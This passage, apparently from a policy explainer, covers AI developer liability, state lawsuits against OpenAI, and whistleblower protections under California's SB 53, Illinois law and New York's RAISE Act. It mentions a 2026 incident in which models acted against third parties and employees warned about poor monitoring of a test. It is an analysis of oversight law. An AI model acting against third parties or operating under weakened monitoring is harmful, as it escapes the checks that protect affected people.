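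Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own account of the incident. If that account helps somebody win damages, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less after an incident of their own. But a court can order a company to produce documents it would never have published, so a lawsuit may reveal more than a voluntary report. A settlement could keep those documents private.

State officials can sue over claims about safety without a frontier AI law. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

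Some lawyers would leave the rest to the courts, which have applied negligence law to new machines for more than a century. Courts can adjust the standard of care as the technology changes, and a company that took every reasonable precaution would not have to pay for an attack it couldn't have prevented. But courts take years to settle these questions, and in the meantime neither developers nor victims know who would be held liable.

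The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could cover both Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The EU has already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product and lets people claim for certain kinds of harm without proving negligence. It applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, but protects only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it.

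### Employees who object

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can ask a court for an immediate order and recover legal fees.

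The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify. An engineer who happened to see a bad test result might not, and neither would a contractor or an outside tester. Illinois uses the same definition. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, although the state's general labour law protects employees who report lawbreaking or a serious danger to the public. General whistleblower laws in California and Illinois still apply to employees whom the AI laws leave out.

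SB 53 was already in force when the two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring in 2026. If the law covered their jobs, OpenAI could not lawfully have punished them for reporting a violation of the company's published framework. They would have had more difficulty claiming protection for a report based on the danger itself, because they would have needed reasonable cause to link poor monitoring of a test to a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

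The law also gave covered employees a way to report concerns without going through the executives. A large developer must have an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. California's SB 53 already requires this channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as Illinois's improvement on the California law. A warning sent through it should have reached OpenAI's directors within three months, except any who were among the accused executives. In a team of five, however, colleagues may easily guess who wrote an anonymous report about the team's work.

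Legislators had some reason to draw the protection narrowly. If it covered every employee and every concern, a company might struggle to dismiss anyone who had ever complained, and directors could receive more reports than they could read. But the public learned of the two OpenAI employees' warnings from the New York Times, and journalists are not on the list of protected recipients. SB 53's new protections therefore do not cover an employee who gives the same emails to a newspaper. The law also does not require executives who receive a warning to delay a test or launch while they investigate.
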